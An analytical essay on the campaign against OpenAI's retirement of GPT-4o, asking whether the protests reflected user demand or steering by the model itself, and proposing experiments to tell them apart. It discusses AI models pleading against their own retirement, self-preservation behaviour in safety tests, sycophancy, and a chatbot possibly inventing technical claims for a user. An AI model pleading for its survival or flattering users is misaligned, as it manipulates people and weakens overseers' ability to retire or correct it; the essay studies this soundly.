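Neither of them offered evidence, and roon didn't publish the messages. The dates slightly support kache. Most consumers couldn't use GPT-4o in ChatGPT between 7 and 9 August, and people on the free plan never got it back. The people who had lost access had the most reason to write "bring back 4o". Some could have used it through the API or a workplace account that OpenAI hadn't yet switched over, and anyone could have copied a passage from an old conversation. But if a free user asked ChatGPT for help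 with a message to roon that week, GPT-5 probably wrote it.

Roon could still be right about many of the messages. People who use a chatbot every day use it to write emails, and they have no reason to stop when the email is a complaint. Campaigners have been open about this. A label on a Chinese version of the #keep4o press release credits Anthropic's model Claude with the translation and compilation. The wording is partly Claude's, but Claude had no stake in GPT-4o's survival, and the campaign had already made the same complaints in English.

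Kache could also be right, because people pick up the habits of whoever they talk to. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reported in 2024 that, after ChatGPT's release, speakers in recorded academic talks made more use of "delve" and other words it favours. Some of those speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped to write. Still, a person who had read GPT-4o's prose for hours a day over a year would probably show some trace of it in their own.

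Platformer pointed to one such trace, the older models' frequent use of sentences like "it's not X — it's Y". The protesters' writing is full of them. A post in Lai's sample said that 4o "isn't just output — it's continuity, trust, and healing". Dana wrote that the change was "not an upgrade" but "the loss of something unique". The #Keep4o Community opened its May 2026 case file with "This is not a petition. This is not nostalgia."

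A chatbot may have written some of these lines, or their writers may have picked up the phrasing from one. But campaigners used this construction long before chatbots existed, and these campaigners had a particular need for it. Their critics kept telling them that GPT-4o was just a program and that they were just nostalgic, and it is hard to reject a description without first saying what the thing is not.

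Software can't settle such cases reliably. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. It worked especially badly on passages under 1,000 characters, which would include many private messages, and OpenAI withdrew it that July. Also in 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, and the detectors wrongly attributed an average of 61% of them to AI. This matters here because Wu counted posts from the movement in 38 languages.

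Detectors have improved since then, and some people are very good at recognizing AI text. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer gave 300 articles to five people who often used chatbots for writing, and the majority verdict was wrong about only one. Roon presumably has similar expertise. But an article gives a reader much more to go on than a short plea does, and its writer usually hasn't spent the past year talking to the suspected model.

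That second difference can make a reader's suspicions much less reliable. Suppose 30 of every 100 messages to roon came from a chatbot and users wrote the other 70. A reader who spots 90% of the chatbot's messages and wrongly suspects 5% of the rest will flag about 30, and nearly nine in ten of those suspicions will be correct. Now suppose the users have absorbed so much of GPT-4o's style that the reader wrongly suspects 40% of what they wrote. The reader will flag 55 messages and be wrong about half of them, though the two situations will feel much the same to the reader.

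Reports of AI-written complaints continued after August. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), a summary of a segment from the same technology show, includes a claim by Rune Kvist, who works at another company, AIUC. He said that OpenAI employees were receiving threatening messages about GPT-4o and that many appeared to be AI-generated. The claim is second-hand, and nobody seems to have examined the messages. GPT-4o was available to subscribers by then, so it could have written them.

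The timing also suggests that a person provoked some of the anger. The summary is dated 10 November 2025. Four days earlier, according to Wu, roon posted that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", and later deleted the post. Some of the anger that month was probably directed at roon.

We can't tell from the research on #keep4o how much of the protest a chatbot wrote. Lai kept posts from automated accounts and listed the performative nature of social media among the study's limitations, but didn't discuss AI-written posts. In some cases a person and a chatbot write the words together, and the person means them, so they are hard to credit to only one of them. Sixth Tone describes a Chinese user, known as SkeweredKebab, who held a funeral for her digital husband on the evening of GPT-4o's retirement. She and the model recited lines they had created together in earlier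 conversations.

AI drafting makes it harder for a company to judge how much customers care from the number of messages it receives. A customer who spends an hour on a letter probably cares a great deal, while one who spends a minute asking for a draft may care much less, so an employee who receives 100 eloquent letters may overestimate how strongly people feel. Ignoring letters that sound like GPT-4o wouldn't correct the error, because the chatbot also helps people who care deeply but write badly, including many of the neurodivergent users the campaign claims to speak for.

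### Whose reasons they were

A teacher who plans lessons with GPT-4o might read that OpenAI is retiring it, decide to object, and ask the model for a 300-word petition explaining that the change will set her work back a month. The model writes every word, but she would have complained anyway for the same reason, and Claude could have written the draft just as well. Her petition reflects user-driven demand, even though a detector would flag all of it as AI-written.

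Suppose a man tells GPT-4o that he'll miss it, and it generates a reply describing its fear of what will happen on 13 February. He is shaken, and that evening he writes to OpenAI in his own words, begging the company not to kill the model. An AI-text detector would find nothing in his message, yet he wrote it because of something the model had generated about its own survival. This is steering, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to fear.

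So knowing who wrote a letter doesn't reliably show where its reasons came from. Even if Roon was right about every message, we can't tell from that whether the senders were more like the teacher or the man.

Many real cases will lie between them. Suppose GPT-4o adds a paragraph to the teacher's petition claiming that deleting a model is cruel to it, and she keeps the paragraph because it sounds moving. Some readers then sign because of that paragraph. Her own protest is still user-driven, but the model has given those readers a reason for theirs. A model that tends to agree with its users could also strengthen a protest without adding any reasons. If she had asked whether a petition was worth the trouble, an enthusiastic yes might have led her to act when she would otherwise have only grumbled.

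Some of the campaign's arguments rest on OpenAI's conduct, and we can trace the reasons for them without seeing anyone's chats. The petition *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* objects to the routing of GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5, and quotes both Altman's promise to "treat adult users like adults" and a page from OpenAI's help centre. The #keep4o movement presented its press release as a response to the announcement of 29 January and to earlier broken promises. A chatbot might have helped to find or arrange these quotations, but they came from OpenAI's own staff, and customers had reason to resent the change.

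In Wu's data, this kind of reason seems to have been behind the most common demand. Of the posts asking OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 38% appealed to users' rights and only 9% to trust or a relationship with GPT-4o. Of the much smaller group making broad claims about the rights and welfare of users or AI, 41% appealed to trust or a relationship. The sorting of demands is still untested, but the gap is wide. If GPT-4o's replies gave people reasons to protest, those reasons are more likely to appear in the smaller group, because those people wrote more often about their interactions with the model.

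Some reasons for the protests have no traceable origin. *Tamper-Override in Progress* (Elena, 2026) is a post on OpenAI's forum from May 2026, three months after the retirement, demanding that the company restore GPT-4o. Elena claimed that the servers were ready to run the model, that only two settings blocked its return, and that internal deadlines for removing those settings had passed. Elena attributed these details to internal records and to status banners that appeared briefly in ChatGPT. Other members replied that nobody outside the company could verify any of it, and one said they had seen no sign that the model was returning.

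Nobody in the thread established where the timeline came from. It may have come from a chatbot, since chatbots readily produce convincing technical detail, or from a misreading of real messages on the screen. If a chatbot did supply it, it also supplied the grounds for the demand, and by that date the chatbot was probably not GPT-4o. A newer model that goes along with a user's hopes can keep a campaign for an older model going.

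### Eight months later

The campaign was still going in October 2026, eight months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. On 11 October the main petition had 23,930 signatures, according to 量子位. It had gained 2,000 to 3,000 since mid-February, depending on which count from that month is right. That is roughly ten a day, compared with several hundred a day in the two weeks before the retirement. A small group of committed people remained. More than thirty of them had held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February.

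Their demands had shrunk. In August 2025 they wanted GPT-4o back, and in September they wanted OpenAI to stop substituting other models for it. When OpenAI announced the model's retirement, some began asking the company to publish its weights so that others could run it. A petition for the weights has only 472 signatures, but in July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation made the same request. On 7 October a long-standing supporter, BlueBeba, proposed that OpenAI release the trained model without its training data or methods.

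Real demand could easily last this long, as it did among Newton owners. GPT-4o also wasn't available in ChatGPT after February, so its replies there can't have been renewing people's commitment day by day.

Influence could last just as long, because people convinced by GPT-4o's replies in 2025 that it could suffer would still have the old conversations to reread and a community that shared the belief. GPT-4o was also still partly available. BlueBeba had used it for a live video conversation only days before making the October proposal, and some versions were still running in the API.

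The coalition's fallback request is the hardest to explain as an ordinary customer's. If OpenAI won't publish the weights, the coalition wants it to promise not to delete them. Subscribers couldn't use a file locked in OpenAI's storage, but the request makes sense for people who hope OpenAI will one day sell access again, want the model preserved as history, or think deleting GPT-4o would kill it. Supporters who believe deletion would kill it may have learned that from GPT-4o, and its retirement gave them no reason to change their minds.

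## How far backlash has limited developers' choices

GPT-4o is still missing from ChatGPT, so the campaign has failed in its main aim. But a company can refuse the main demand and still change its plans. If GPT-4o's replies did help to shape the protests, the importance of that depends on how far OpenAI gave way. Protest can affect a retirement in four ways:

- Delay: the developer retires the model later than it had planned.
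- Continued paid access: the developer withdraws the model from most people but keeps it for those who pay.
- Imitation: the developer gives later models the traits that people liked in the old one.
- Veto: the developer abandons the retirement for good.

Delay, continued paid access and imitation have all happened. No developer appears to have accepted a veto.

### What OpenAI gave the protesters

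In August 2025 OpenAI took about a day to reverse its decision to retire GPT-4o. It later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had asked for more time to move "key use cases" such as creative ideation, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. The need for more time was temporary, but the preference for warmth was not, and OpenAI addressed it by changing the personality of later models. In January 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-4o's retirement as the end of that process, saying that the improvements were in place and most people had moved to GPT-5.2.

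The protest won subscribers about six more months with GPT-4o. People on the free plan, who were most of ChatGPT's users, won nothing, and they had no subscription to cancel. Even subscribers got less than they had asked for, because OpenAI soon introduced its safety routing system, which let it keep control over the replies that worried it most.

OpenAI had also planned to end ChatGPT's Standard voice mode in September 2025, but kept it after users complained. It will now end both Standard and the newer Advanced mode on 11 December 2026. According to OpenAI's *Release notes*, almost everyone who talks to ChatGPT aloud now uses GPT-Live, a voice model introduced in July, and OpenAI is applying what it learned from the old modes to the new one. TechRadar's *I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me* reports angry posts from a small but vocal group. With both GPT-4o and the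 voice modes, OpenAI delayed the withdrawal, built a successor that borrowed from the old product, and waited until few people still used the old one.

### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI's main evidence for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure is a fair measure of how little of ChatGPT's traffic depended on the model, but it understates GPT-4o's popularity among paying users, the only people who could choose it.

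We can correct for this by dividing 0.1% by the share of users who had access. If 5% of users were paying, for example, the figure becomes 2%. OpenAI had also made other models the default, and most people stay with the default, as they did when GPT-4o was the default. OpenAI's own decisions therefore partly explain the low figure.

The campaigners are right to object to the denominator, but correcting it doesn't help them much, because on the same assumption about 98% of subscribers were using something else on a typical day. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* puts GPT-4o's remaining users at roughly 800,000. If they had all been paying $20 a month for Plus and had all cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a month, or $192 million a year. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had recently said that annualised revenue was above $20 billion. The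 "Global Cancellation Strike" was unlikely to change OpenAI's mind, since even a complete walkout would have cost the company only about 1% of its revenue.

Retiring the model also saved OpenAI money and effort, because every available model needs computing capacity and maintenance, however few people use it. OpenAI said the retirement would let it focus on the models most people used.

### Notice since GPT-4o

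OpenAI has continued to retire models from ChatGPT. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's release notes, which Releasebot republishes in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

| Withdrawn from ChatGPT | Announced | Withdrawal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first time | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | none |
| GPT-4o, second time | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
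| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| Standard and Advanced voice | 10 November 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 31 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 | 30 days |

Users now seem to get more warning than they did in August 2025, and the backlash is a likely reason, since lack of notice was one of the main complaints. But the improvement isn't consistent. The release note about removing GPT-5.5 is dated 14 October 2026, the day the model left ChatGPT, so its users may have had no warning unless OpenAI told them some other way.

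Giving users more notice hasn't given them more influence over the decision. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 on schedule, citing "limited usage", and The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reports that paying users could keep it only until the scheduled date. Users have also complained about the plan to retire GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes fans who consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. OpenAI has made a few exceptions, such as letting workspaces that must process their data in the United Arab Emirates keep one version of GPT-5.6 for now, but none restores GPT-5.6 Sol to ordinary subscribers' chats.

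GPT-5.6 Sol will have been in ChatGPT for only 167 days, about a quarter of GPT-4o's 641. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an August update that made it offer useful corrections when agreeing wouldn't help. If people are mourning it anyway, a retirement can upset users even when they haven't had the model long and it doesn't flatter them. But the complaints could just be the usual grumbling about change, and nobody has studied them as Wu and Lai studied #keep4o.

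### Software developers' complaints

Software developers have had even less success in changing OpenAI's plans. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available API model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each got six months. So did the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose shutdown OpenAI announced on 22 April, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). The last two dated versions of GPT-4o are getting only three months before their shutdown in January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice.

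The API shutdown also ends one way people could keep using GPT-4o. Some customers have fine-tuned the model, training a private version further on their own examples. Those versions will stop working on the same day as the models they came from. The suggested replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less, but it is a reasoning model and will behave differently.

A thread on OpenAI's community forum complaining that the January shutdown lacked the required notice had no replies by mid-November. In other threads, users have pleaded to keep GPT-4.1, the speech models tts-1 and tts-1-hd ("familiar voices matter") and an image generator whose loss might spoil the look of a game. One user asked OpenAI to release the weights of Sora 2, a video model, before its shutdown. None of these pleas appears to have changed a shutdown date.

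These threads support the sceptic's view, because an image generator can't persuade anyone to defend it. Its users protested because they had built something that depended on it. But the threads drew only a few replies, so they don't show that tools like these could inspire a protest on the scale of #keep4o.

There is less evidence of protest against other companies than against OpenAI. In a post on Google's developer forum, *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a user asks Google to keep its Gemini 2.5 Pro model online and cites the GPT-4o campaign as a warning. The user claims that many developers and heavy users want the same, but the only visible reply came from one person, who sympathised and suggested using the official feedback form.

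### Anthropic's interviews with retiring models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised more than OpenAI has, without facing a campaign as large as #keep4o. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retirement and record the answers. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that retired models are almost never completely deleted, and that at least one company puts old models in cold storage and interviews them.

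Anthropic gave several reasons for its policy. Some users value particular models, and researchers may want to study old ones. Some Claude models had behaved badly in safety tests when they faced replacement. Models might also have interests that deserve some consideration. Only the first reason is about users, so the policy is weak evidence that users' attachment to a model can change a company's decisions.

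Anthropic tried out its retirement interviews on Claude Sonnet 3.6 in late 2025. The model's answers described its attitude to its own retirement as neutral, and included recommendations to make such interviews standard and to help users attached to a particular model. Anthropic adopted both suggestions, and its help pages now advise people on adapting to a new model's character.

When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, the model's interview answers described it as "at peace" and expressed a wish to share its "musings, insights, or creative works". The interviewer proposed a blog, and the model's reply welcomed the idea. Anthropic then set up Claude's Corner on Substack, with a notice that Opus 3 doesn't speak for the company. It also kept the model available to paying subscribers after its retirement.

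In these two cases a model's outputs about retirement directly changed what a company did, without attached users having to relay them. No such direct effect is on record for GPT-4o. The influence was still very limited, because Anthropic asked the questions, its interviewer proposed the blog, and the company never committed to following a model's stated preferences. Both requests were also easy to grant. A better test would be an interview that produced a request the company would find hard to grant, such as indefinite public access to a model it wanted to withdraw.

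Concern for users and concern for models can lead to different measures. A month's notice helps a subscriber who has to rebuild a workflow, but it does nothing for the model. The blog Claude's Corner might serve an interest of Opus 3, if Opus 3 has any, but it is little use to a person who misses talking with the model. Storing a model's weights lets the company bring it back later, but doesn't help people who relied on it for writing or emotional support while it is unavailable.

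OpenAI's concessions over GPT-4o were all for users, who got more time, paid access and a choice of tone. In its January announcement, the company did not mention preserving the weights. For protesters who believe that deleting GPT-4o would kill it, a promise to preserve them might matter more than another six months of access, and it would cost OpenAI much less. It could also make later retirements easier, as long as people didn't take it as a sign that the model was coming back.

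### Why imitation may matter most

Copying a retired model's traits into the next model can affect everyone who uses the new one, whereas delaying a retirement is temporary and paid access reaches only the people who pay. In its January announcement, OpenAI credited feedback about GPT-4o with better support for creative work in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, as well as the changes to personality and the controls for warmth.

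If the complaints made the default model warmer, the 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o each day helped set the tone for everyone else, most of whom had never asked for the change. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by August 2026.

Traits can also outlast any single model when a company responds to protest by copying what people missed into newer ones. Training on approval may already reinforce a taste for warmth, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggested, and protest that gets this response adds to that. GPT-5.1 is itself due to leave the API on 1 April 2027, but the cycle could continue without it.

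This resembles the claim that personas spread, except that here the trait that spreads is ordinary friendliness and the company copies it. Nobody has to intend the outcome, and a company may see each step as listening to its customers.

OpenAI can still choose which traits to copy. Its update to GPT-5.6 Sol encouraged corrections, and Releasebot's notes for 29 October 2026 list a version of GPT-6 with less "overly flattering language". The GPT-6 update went to signed-out users and people on the free and cheaper Go plans. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the fallback model used after they reach their message limit. The notes don't include a reason for leaving the subscribers' main model unchanged, but that model may already have flattered people less.

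Developers can copy one trait of a model without copying the rest. The same feedback informed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, yet GPT-5.2 had about three times the self-preservation rate in tests by Migliarini and colleagues. Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and sycophancy may be harder to separate. Making warmth a setting reduces the risk of sycophancy for people who don't change it, but those who want the most warmth remain the most exposed.

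We also don't know how much of the imitation was due to the protests. OpenAI already collected thumbs-up ratings and ran A/B tests, and either could have led it to a friendlier model even if nobody had posted under #keep4o. It also had a reason to tell angry customers that their complaints had shaped the new product. Many campaigners still complained that GPT-4o had no adequate replacement.

### If the reason for a retirement is safety

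A sceptic can explain all of OpenAI's concessions as ordinary business. The company restored GPT-4o for paying users, retired it when few of them still used it, and copied the features that might keep them from leaving. Companies have long responded to paying customers like this, and Coca-Cola made a fuller concession when it brought back its old recipe.

This is probably a good account of OpenAI's motives. It also describes how AI influence would work, if there were any. A company that responds to paying customers will do so whatever has made them angry. If a model's replies had made them angrier, the company would see only an increase in complaints and cancellations.

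Backlash would have more serious consequences if a company wanted to retire a model because it was dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. If the problem had gone unnoticed for a year, and millions of people had become used to a chatbot that praised their plans and took their side in every quarrel, the reasons for withdrawing it would have been stronger, but so would the protest. Some of the protesters would have been people the model had harmed.

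Even delaying the retirement of a harmful model could do damage. If a model with 800,000 users seriously harmed one in every 10,000 of them each month, keeping it for six more months would seriously harm 480 people. The same delay is harmless if the company is retiring the model only to save computing power, which is roughly the reason OpenAI gave for retiring GPT-4o.

In January 2026, OpenAI gave no safety reason for retiring GPT-4o, and ChatAI notes that the company did not directly connect the decision with criticism of the model's sycophancy. OpenAI may have had safety reasons it kept private, since families of people who had killed themselves were by then suing it over conversations with ChatGPT. Saying that few people used the model was safer in court than saying it was dangerous, and it avoided an argument with users who resented being called addicted or deluded.

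The post about Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests how that argument would go. It argues that "what a company defines as 'safety' can actively cause harm", and that disabled and neurodivergent people, among others, lose most when companies remove a model they depend on. Companies can be wrong about safety, and losing a useful model does real harm. But people can make the same argument against any safety retirement, justified or not, and those who are attached to the model will find it persuasive either way.

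OpenAI's announcement shows some of this pressure. The company promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy" replies, and progress towards a version of ChatGPT for adults based on "treating adults like adults", the phrase campaigners had quoted back at it. These changes might be improvements, since needless refusals help nobody. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had introduced software to predict which users were under 18. It also kept its system for routing sensitive conversations after subscribers protested against it in September 2025. The protests have therefore made OpenAI less cautious in some respects, but we know of no major safety measure that they have defeated.

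The closest precedent for retiring a model over safety may be August 2025 rather than February 2026. By February, OpenAI had spent six months moving people to other models, and too few still wanted GPT-4o to stop its retirement. A company that discovers a serious danger in its default model can't wait for users to move. In August, OpenAI suddenly removed a model that a great many people were using, and it reversed the decision within a day. But reversing it only meant giving up a simpler model menu, and a company that knew its model was hurting people would have much more reason to refuse.

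OpenAI's API policy reserves the right to act faster when safety requires it. This could explain why the last versions of GPT-4o are getting three months' notice instead of six. But OpenAI is retiring GPT-4.1 and two smaller models on the same day with the same notice, so a safety concern specific to GPT-4o is unlikely. Because OpenAI published no reason, customers can't tell whether it used the exception or broke its promise.

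## What evidence would tell steering from demand

Posts and petition counts show that people protested over GPT-4o, but not what the same people would have done if the model's replies had been different. To learn that, researchers would have to compare people who received one kind of reply with similar people who received another. Three views of the backlash predict different results:

- On the consumer view, people protested because they lost a product they preferred, and nothing the model generated about its retirement made a difference.
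- On the trained-warmth view, training on user approval made GPT-4o warm, its warmth made people attached, and their attachment made the protest larger.
- On the steering view, in the narrow form that a test can isolate, replies about the retirement led people to protest who otherwise wouldn't have.

This form of the steering view doesn't require models to plan or personas to spread. All three views could be partly right, so the tests should measure how much of the backlash each one explains.

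| Test | Consumer view | Trained-warmth view | Steering view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs from before a retirement | Users raise the subject, and pleas don't affect who protests | The same, but people with more warm conversations behind them protest more | Some replies raise the subject or plead, and people who receive them protest more |
| Neutral notice or plea, chosen at random | Equal protest | Equal protest | More protest after the plea |
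| Weeks with a warm or plain model, then withdrawal | Protest matches how good people find the model | More protest after the warm model, even from people who had come to like it less | Extra protest only if the model also pleads |
| Blind comparison of old and new models | Protesters prefer the old model | They prefer its manner, not its help | No clear prediction |
| A matched product that can't converse | Similar protest | Less protest over the product that can't converse | Less, especially if the other product discussed its own withdrawal |
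| Successive training versions | Pleas are rare in all of them | Warmth grows with training on approval, but pleas need not | Pleas are common in the versions people used |
| Protest after removal | Fades as people find substitutes | Fades more slowly among attached users | Fades once the pleas stop, unless they have changed people's beliefs |

### A robot that asked to stay on

The closest experiment to a retirement plea is one that Knox and colleagues cited, which used the small robot Nao. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes planning a week's activities with Nao and answering its questions. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot, which joked and talked about itself with some participants and was polite and machine-like with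 the others. A voice over a loudspeaker then told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Without the plea, we would expect about one of the 43 to have left it on, so the plea probably accounts for 12 of the 13. The groups were small, and the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 13 to 43 percentage points, but even 13 points is a large effect for a single remark. Still, 70% of the people who heard the plea tried to switch the robot off.

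The robot's manner had no detectable effect on that choice. People liked the chattier robot more, and those who liked it more found the decision more stressful, but they weren't significantly more likely to spare it. This is small-scale evidence for the steering view over the trained-warmth view. But ten minutes of jokes is a poor substitute for a year of warm conversation, and leaving a robot on takes no effort or sacrifice, whereas signing a petition takes a little effort and cancelling a subscription means giving something up.

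Among the people who switched the robot off, those who heard a plea from the machine-like version hesitated longest, averaging 14 seconds compared with 6 for the chatty version. Horstmann and colleagues suggest this was because the plea clashed with the robot's earlier behavior. If chatbots have the same effect, a plea from a usually unemotional model could make users hesitate longer than one from a model that is always emotional.

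Participants who disliked robots switched Nao off just as quickly whether or not it objected. *It was Tragic* cites a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues in which people with a positive attitude to robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. People who paid for access to GPT-4o presumably liked chatbots, so a plea might affect them more than it would affect the general public.

Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with a chatbot facing retirement. Other chatbot studies support the idea that a display of emotion can move people to act. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), 38 participants whose chatbot had expressed emotion said this made them feel sympathy and want to comfort it. But people often misjudge the reasons for their own actions. The chatbot also wasn't about to be retired, and comforting it put no pressure on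 a company.

### An invented petition

Suppose OpenAI announces a retirement to 20,000 users of a model and randomly chooses which message each of them gets. Half get a neutral notice, and half get a reply in which the model pleads to stay. Both messages link to the same petition, because if only the plea mentioned it, the trial would also test the effect of telling people about a petition.

Say that 2% sign after the neutral notice and 3% after the plea, which makes 200 signatures and 300. The random choice should make the two groups alike in every other way, so about 200 of the 300 people would have signed anyway. The plea accounts for the other 100, or a third of the signatures in its group:

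(3% − 2%) / 3% = 1/3

Even with groups this large, the data would be compatible with a true share from about 20% to 44%. With 500 people in each group, we would expect 10 signatures in one and 15 in the other, a gap that chance easily produces. Such a trial therefore needs either a great many people or a form of protest more common than signing a petition.

The trial does not show that the other 200 signatures came from ordinary demand. Both groups used the same model, so the comparison cancels out any effect of its warmth. Some of the 200 may have signed because the model was good at their work, and others because training on approval had given it a manner they had come to love. The trial would produce 2% and 3% whatever the mix of these reasons.

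To separate those reasons, a trial has to vary the warmth too. Suppose researchers recruit 40,000 people and give half of them a warm version of a model for several weeks, and half a plain version of the same model. At the end, half of each group get the neutral notice and half get the plea, so there are 10,000 people in each combination. These are invented results:

| Signatures per 10,000 people | Neutral notice | Plea |
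|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 100 | 120 |
| Warm model | 200 | 300 |

Of the 300 signatures from people who received a plea from a warm model, 100 would have come in with a plain model and a neutral notice. Warmth alone adds 100, and a plea alone adds 20. The remaining 80 appear only when people have grown fond of the model and receive a plea from it.

Those 80 signatures depend on both the plea and the warmth, so the credit can't be divided neatly between them. Removing the plea would cut the 300 signatures by 100, or a third, and removing the warmth would cut them by 180, or 60%. Both figures include the same 80 signatures. Even if the trial measures everything perfectly, there may be no single answer to how much of a protest was steering and how much was warmth.

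Real results could be quite different. If all four numbers were close to 200, the consumer view would be right. If a plea worked better from a plain model, as the hesitation in the robot experiment weakly suggests, the bottom right number would be smaller than we would expect from the other three.

Researchers have already used this kind of design with chatbots on a small scale. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), they randomly assigned people to a personified chatbot or an impersonal one, and had it make either an emotional or a logical case for a charity that rescues homeless animals. A researcher in another room typed the chatbot's side from a script. One conversation was enough for that study, but a trial of warmth would take weeks.

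### Weeks of warmth, then withdrawal

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues came close to the warmth half of that design, because it varied a model's warmth and then ended people's access. It included no plea and no way to object, but at the end participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, though Kirk and colleagues caution that they didn't randomly assign people to those two studies.

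The warmer versions increased sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points out of 100, but on average they didn't make people significantly more likely to say goodbye. People with the very coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, and 16% of those who did felt worse afterwards. A trial would therefore have to count signatures, letters or cancellations, because asking people only how sad they were could get the amount of protest badly wrong.

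One honest way to do this would be to give the objection a real chance of working. The researchers could tell participants that the model will be withdrawn on Friday unless enough people ask to keep it for another month. Each request would then be a small protest against a real withdrawal.

Even if more people objected to losing the warm model, that would be consistent with ordinary consumer preference, since customers naturally protest more over a product they like more. The most useful evidence would come from people who grow sadder at parting while enjoying the AI less, as nearly a quarter of participants in the month-long trial did. If they object as often as people who grew fonder of the model, that would count against the consumer view, because customers don't normally fight to keep a product they are tiring of. If objections instead rise with enjoyment, warmth was simply a popular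 feature.

Comparing AI companions with products that can't converse has a similar difficulty, because the answer may depend on what researchers measure. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study that asked users of the companion app Replika to imagine losing their companion, a beloved pet, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. They expected the other losses to disappoint them about as much as losing the companion, which suggests that it is like an ordinary product. But they expected to mourn the companion more than anything else except the pet.

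These were predictions from people who had already chosen to have an AI companion. Mourning also doesn't always lead to protest. A better comparison would count complaints per thousand users, over the same weeks, about two products from the same company with similar numbers of regular users, the same notice of retirement and equally good substitutes. Horstmann and colleagues suggest a laboratory version, in which people switch off either a robot or a device that doesn't interact with them.

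### What chat logs could show

OpenAI's records of conversations from January and February 2026 could show whether GPT-4o brought up its retirement before users did. GPT-4o's training ended before OpenAI announced the retirement, so a reply that gave the date, 13 February, must have taken it from text the model had received. The date could have come from the user's message, a saved memory, a search result or the model's standing instructions. Researchers should therefore count a reply as unprompted only if none of that text mentions the retirement. They should separately count replies that go further than the user did, for example by answering a factual question about the date with a description of fear.

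The frequency of pleas in GPT-4o's replies wouldn't show whether they led users to protest its retirement. Users who received pleas probably differed from those who didn't. Someone who writes "I can't bear to lose you" is more likely to get an emotional reply, and also more likely to protest the retirement regardless of the reply.

OpenAI could get around this because a model picks its words partly by chance. It could take a real conversation up to the user's last message, have GPT-4o answer it 100 times, and count the answers that contain a plea. If 30 do, that user had about a 30% chance of receiving one. Among all the users with a 30% chance, who received a plea was random, much as in a randomised trial. If those who received one went on to protest more, the plea is the likely reason. OpenAI could do this with past conversations, without sending anyone more pleas.

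OpenAI's logs would show that a user asked for a draft letter or cancelled a subscription, but not that the user signed a petition on another website or posted on X, unless the user agreed to link the accounts. To determine whether GPT-4o drafted a letter, the logs would still be far better evidence than the letter's style.

### Comparing versions of a model

A blind comparison can check whether the protesters who said GPT-4o was better than its replacement could tell the two apart. They would talk to both models without labels, then say which they preferred, which was more helpful, and which they thought was GPT-4o. A website that appeared in August 2025 did a simple version of this with unlabelled replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the visitors who posted their results were split. But single replies are a weak test of a preference formed over months.

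If campaigners couldn't tell the models apart in a blind comparison, their anger was probably about losing the choice, which fits the consumer view. If they could, and preferred GPT-4o for its manner but found it no more helpful, that fits the trained-warmth view. Neither result would be much evidence about steering. People who know GPT-4o's style well might also recognise it, so the comparison would not be blind for them.

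*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned participants to discuss a decision with a chatbot running on either the older GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. It also randomized whether the chatbot had an extra instruction to make people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes. A retirement study could use the same design, but replace the instruction with one about the model's future and run for much longer.

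Whether training produced the pleas is a separate question, which a developer could address by testing successive versions of one model. The developer would run the same conversations about retirement on copies from before preference training and after each later update. If pleas became more common after updates that relied on user approval, training on approval would be the first cause to suspect.

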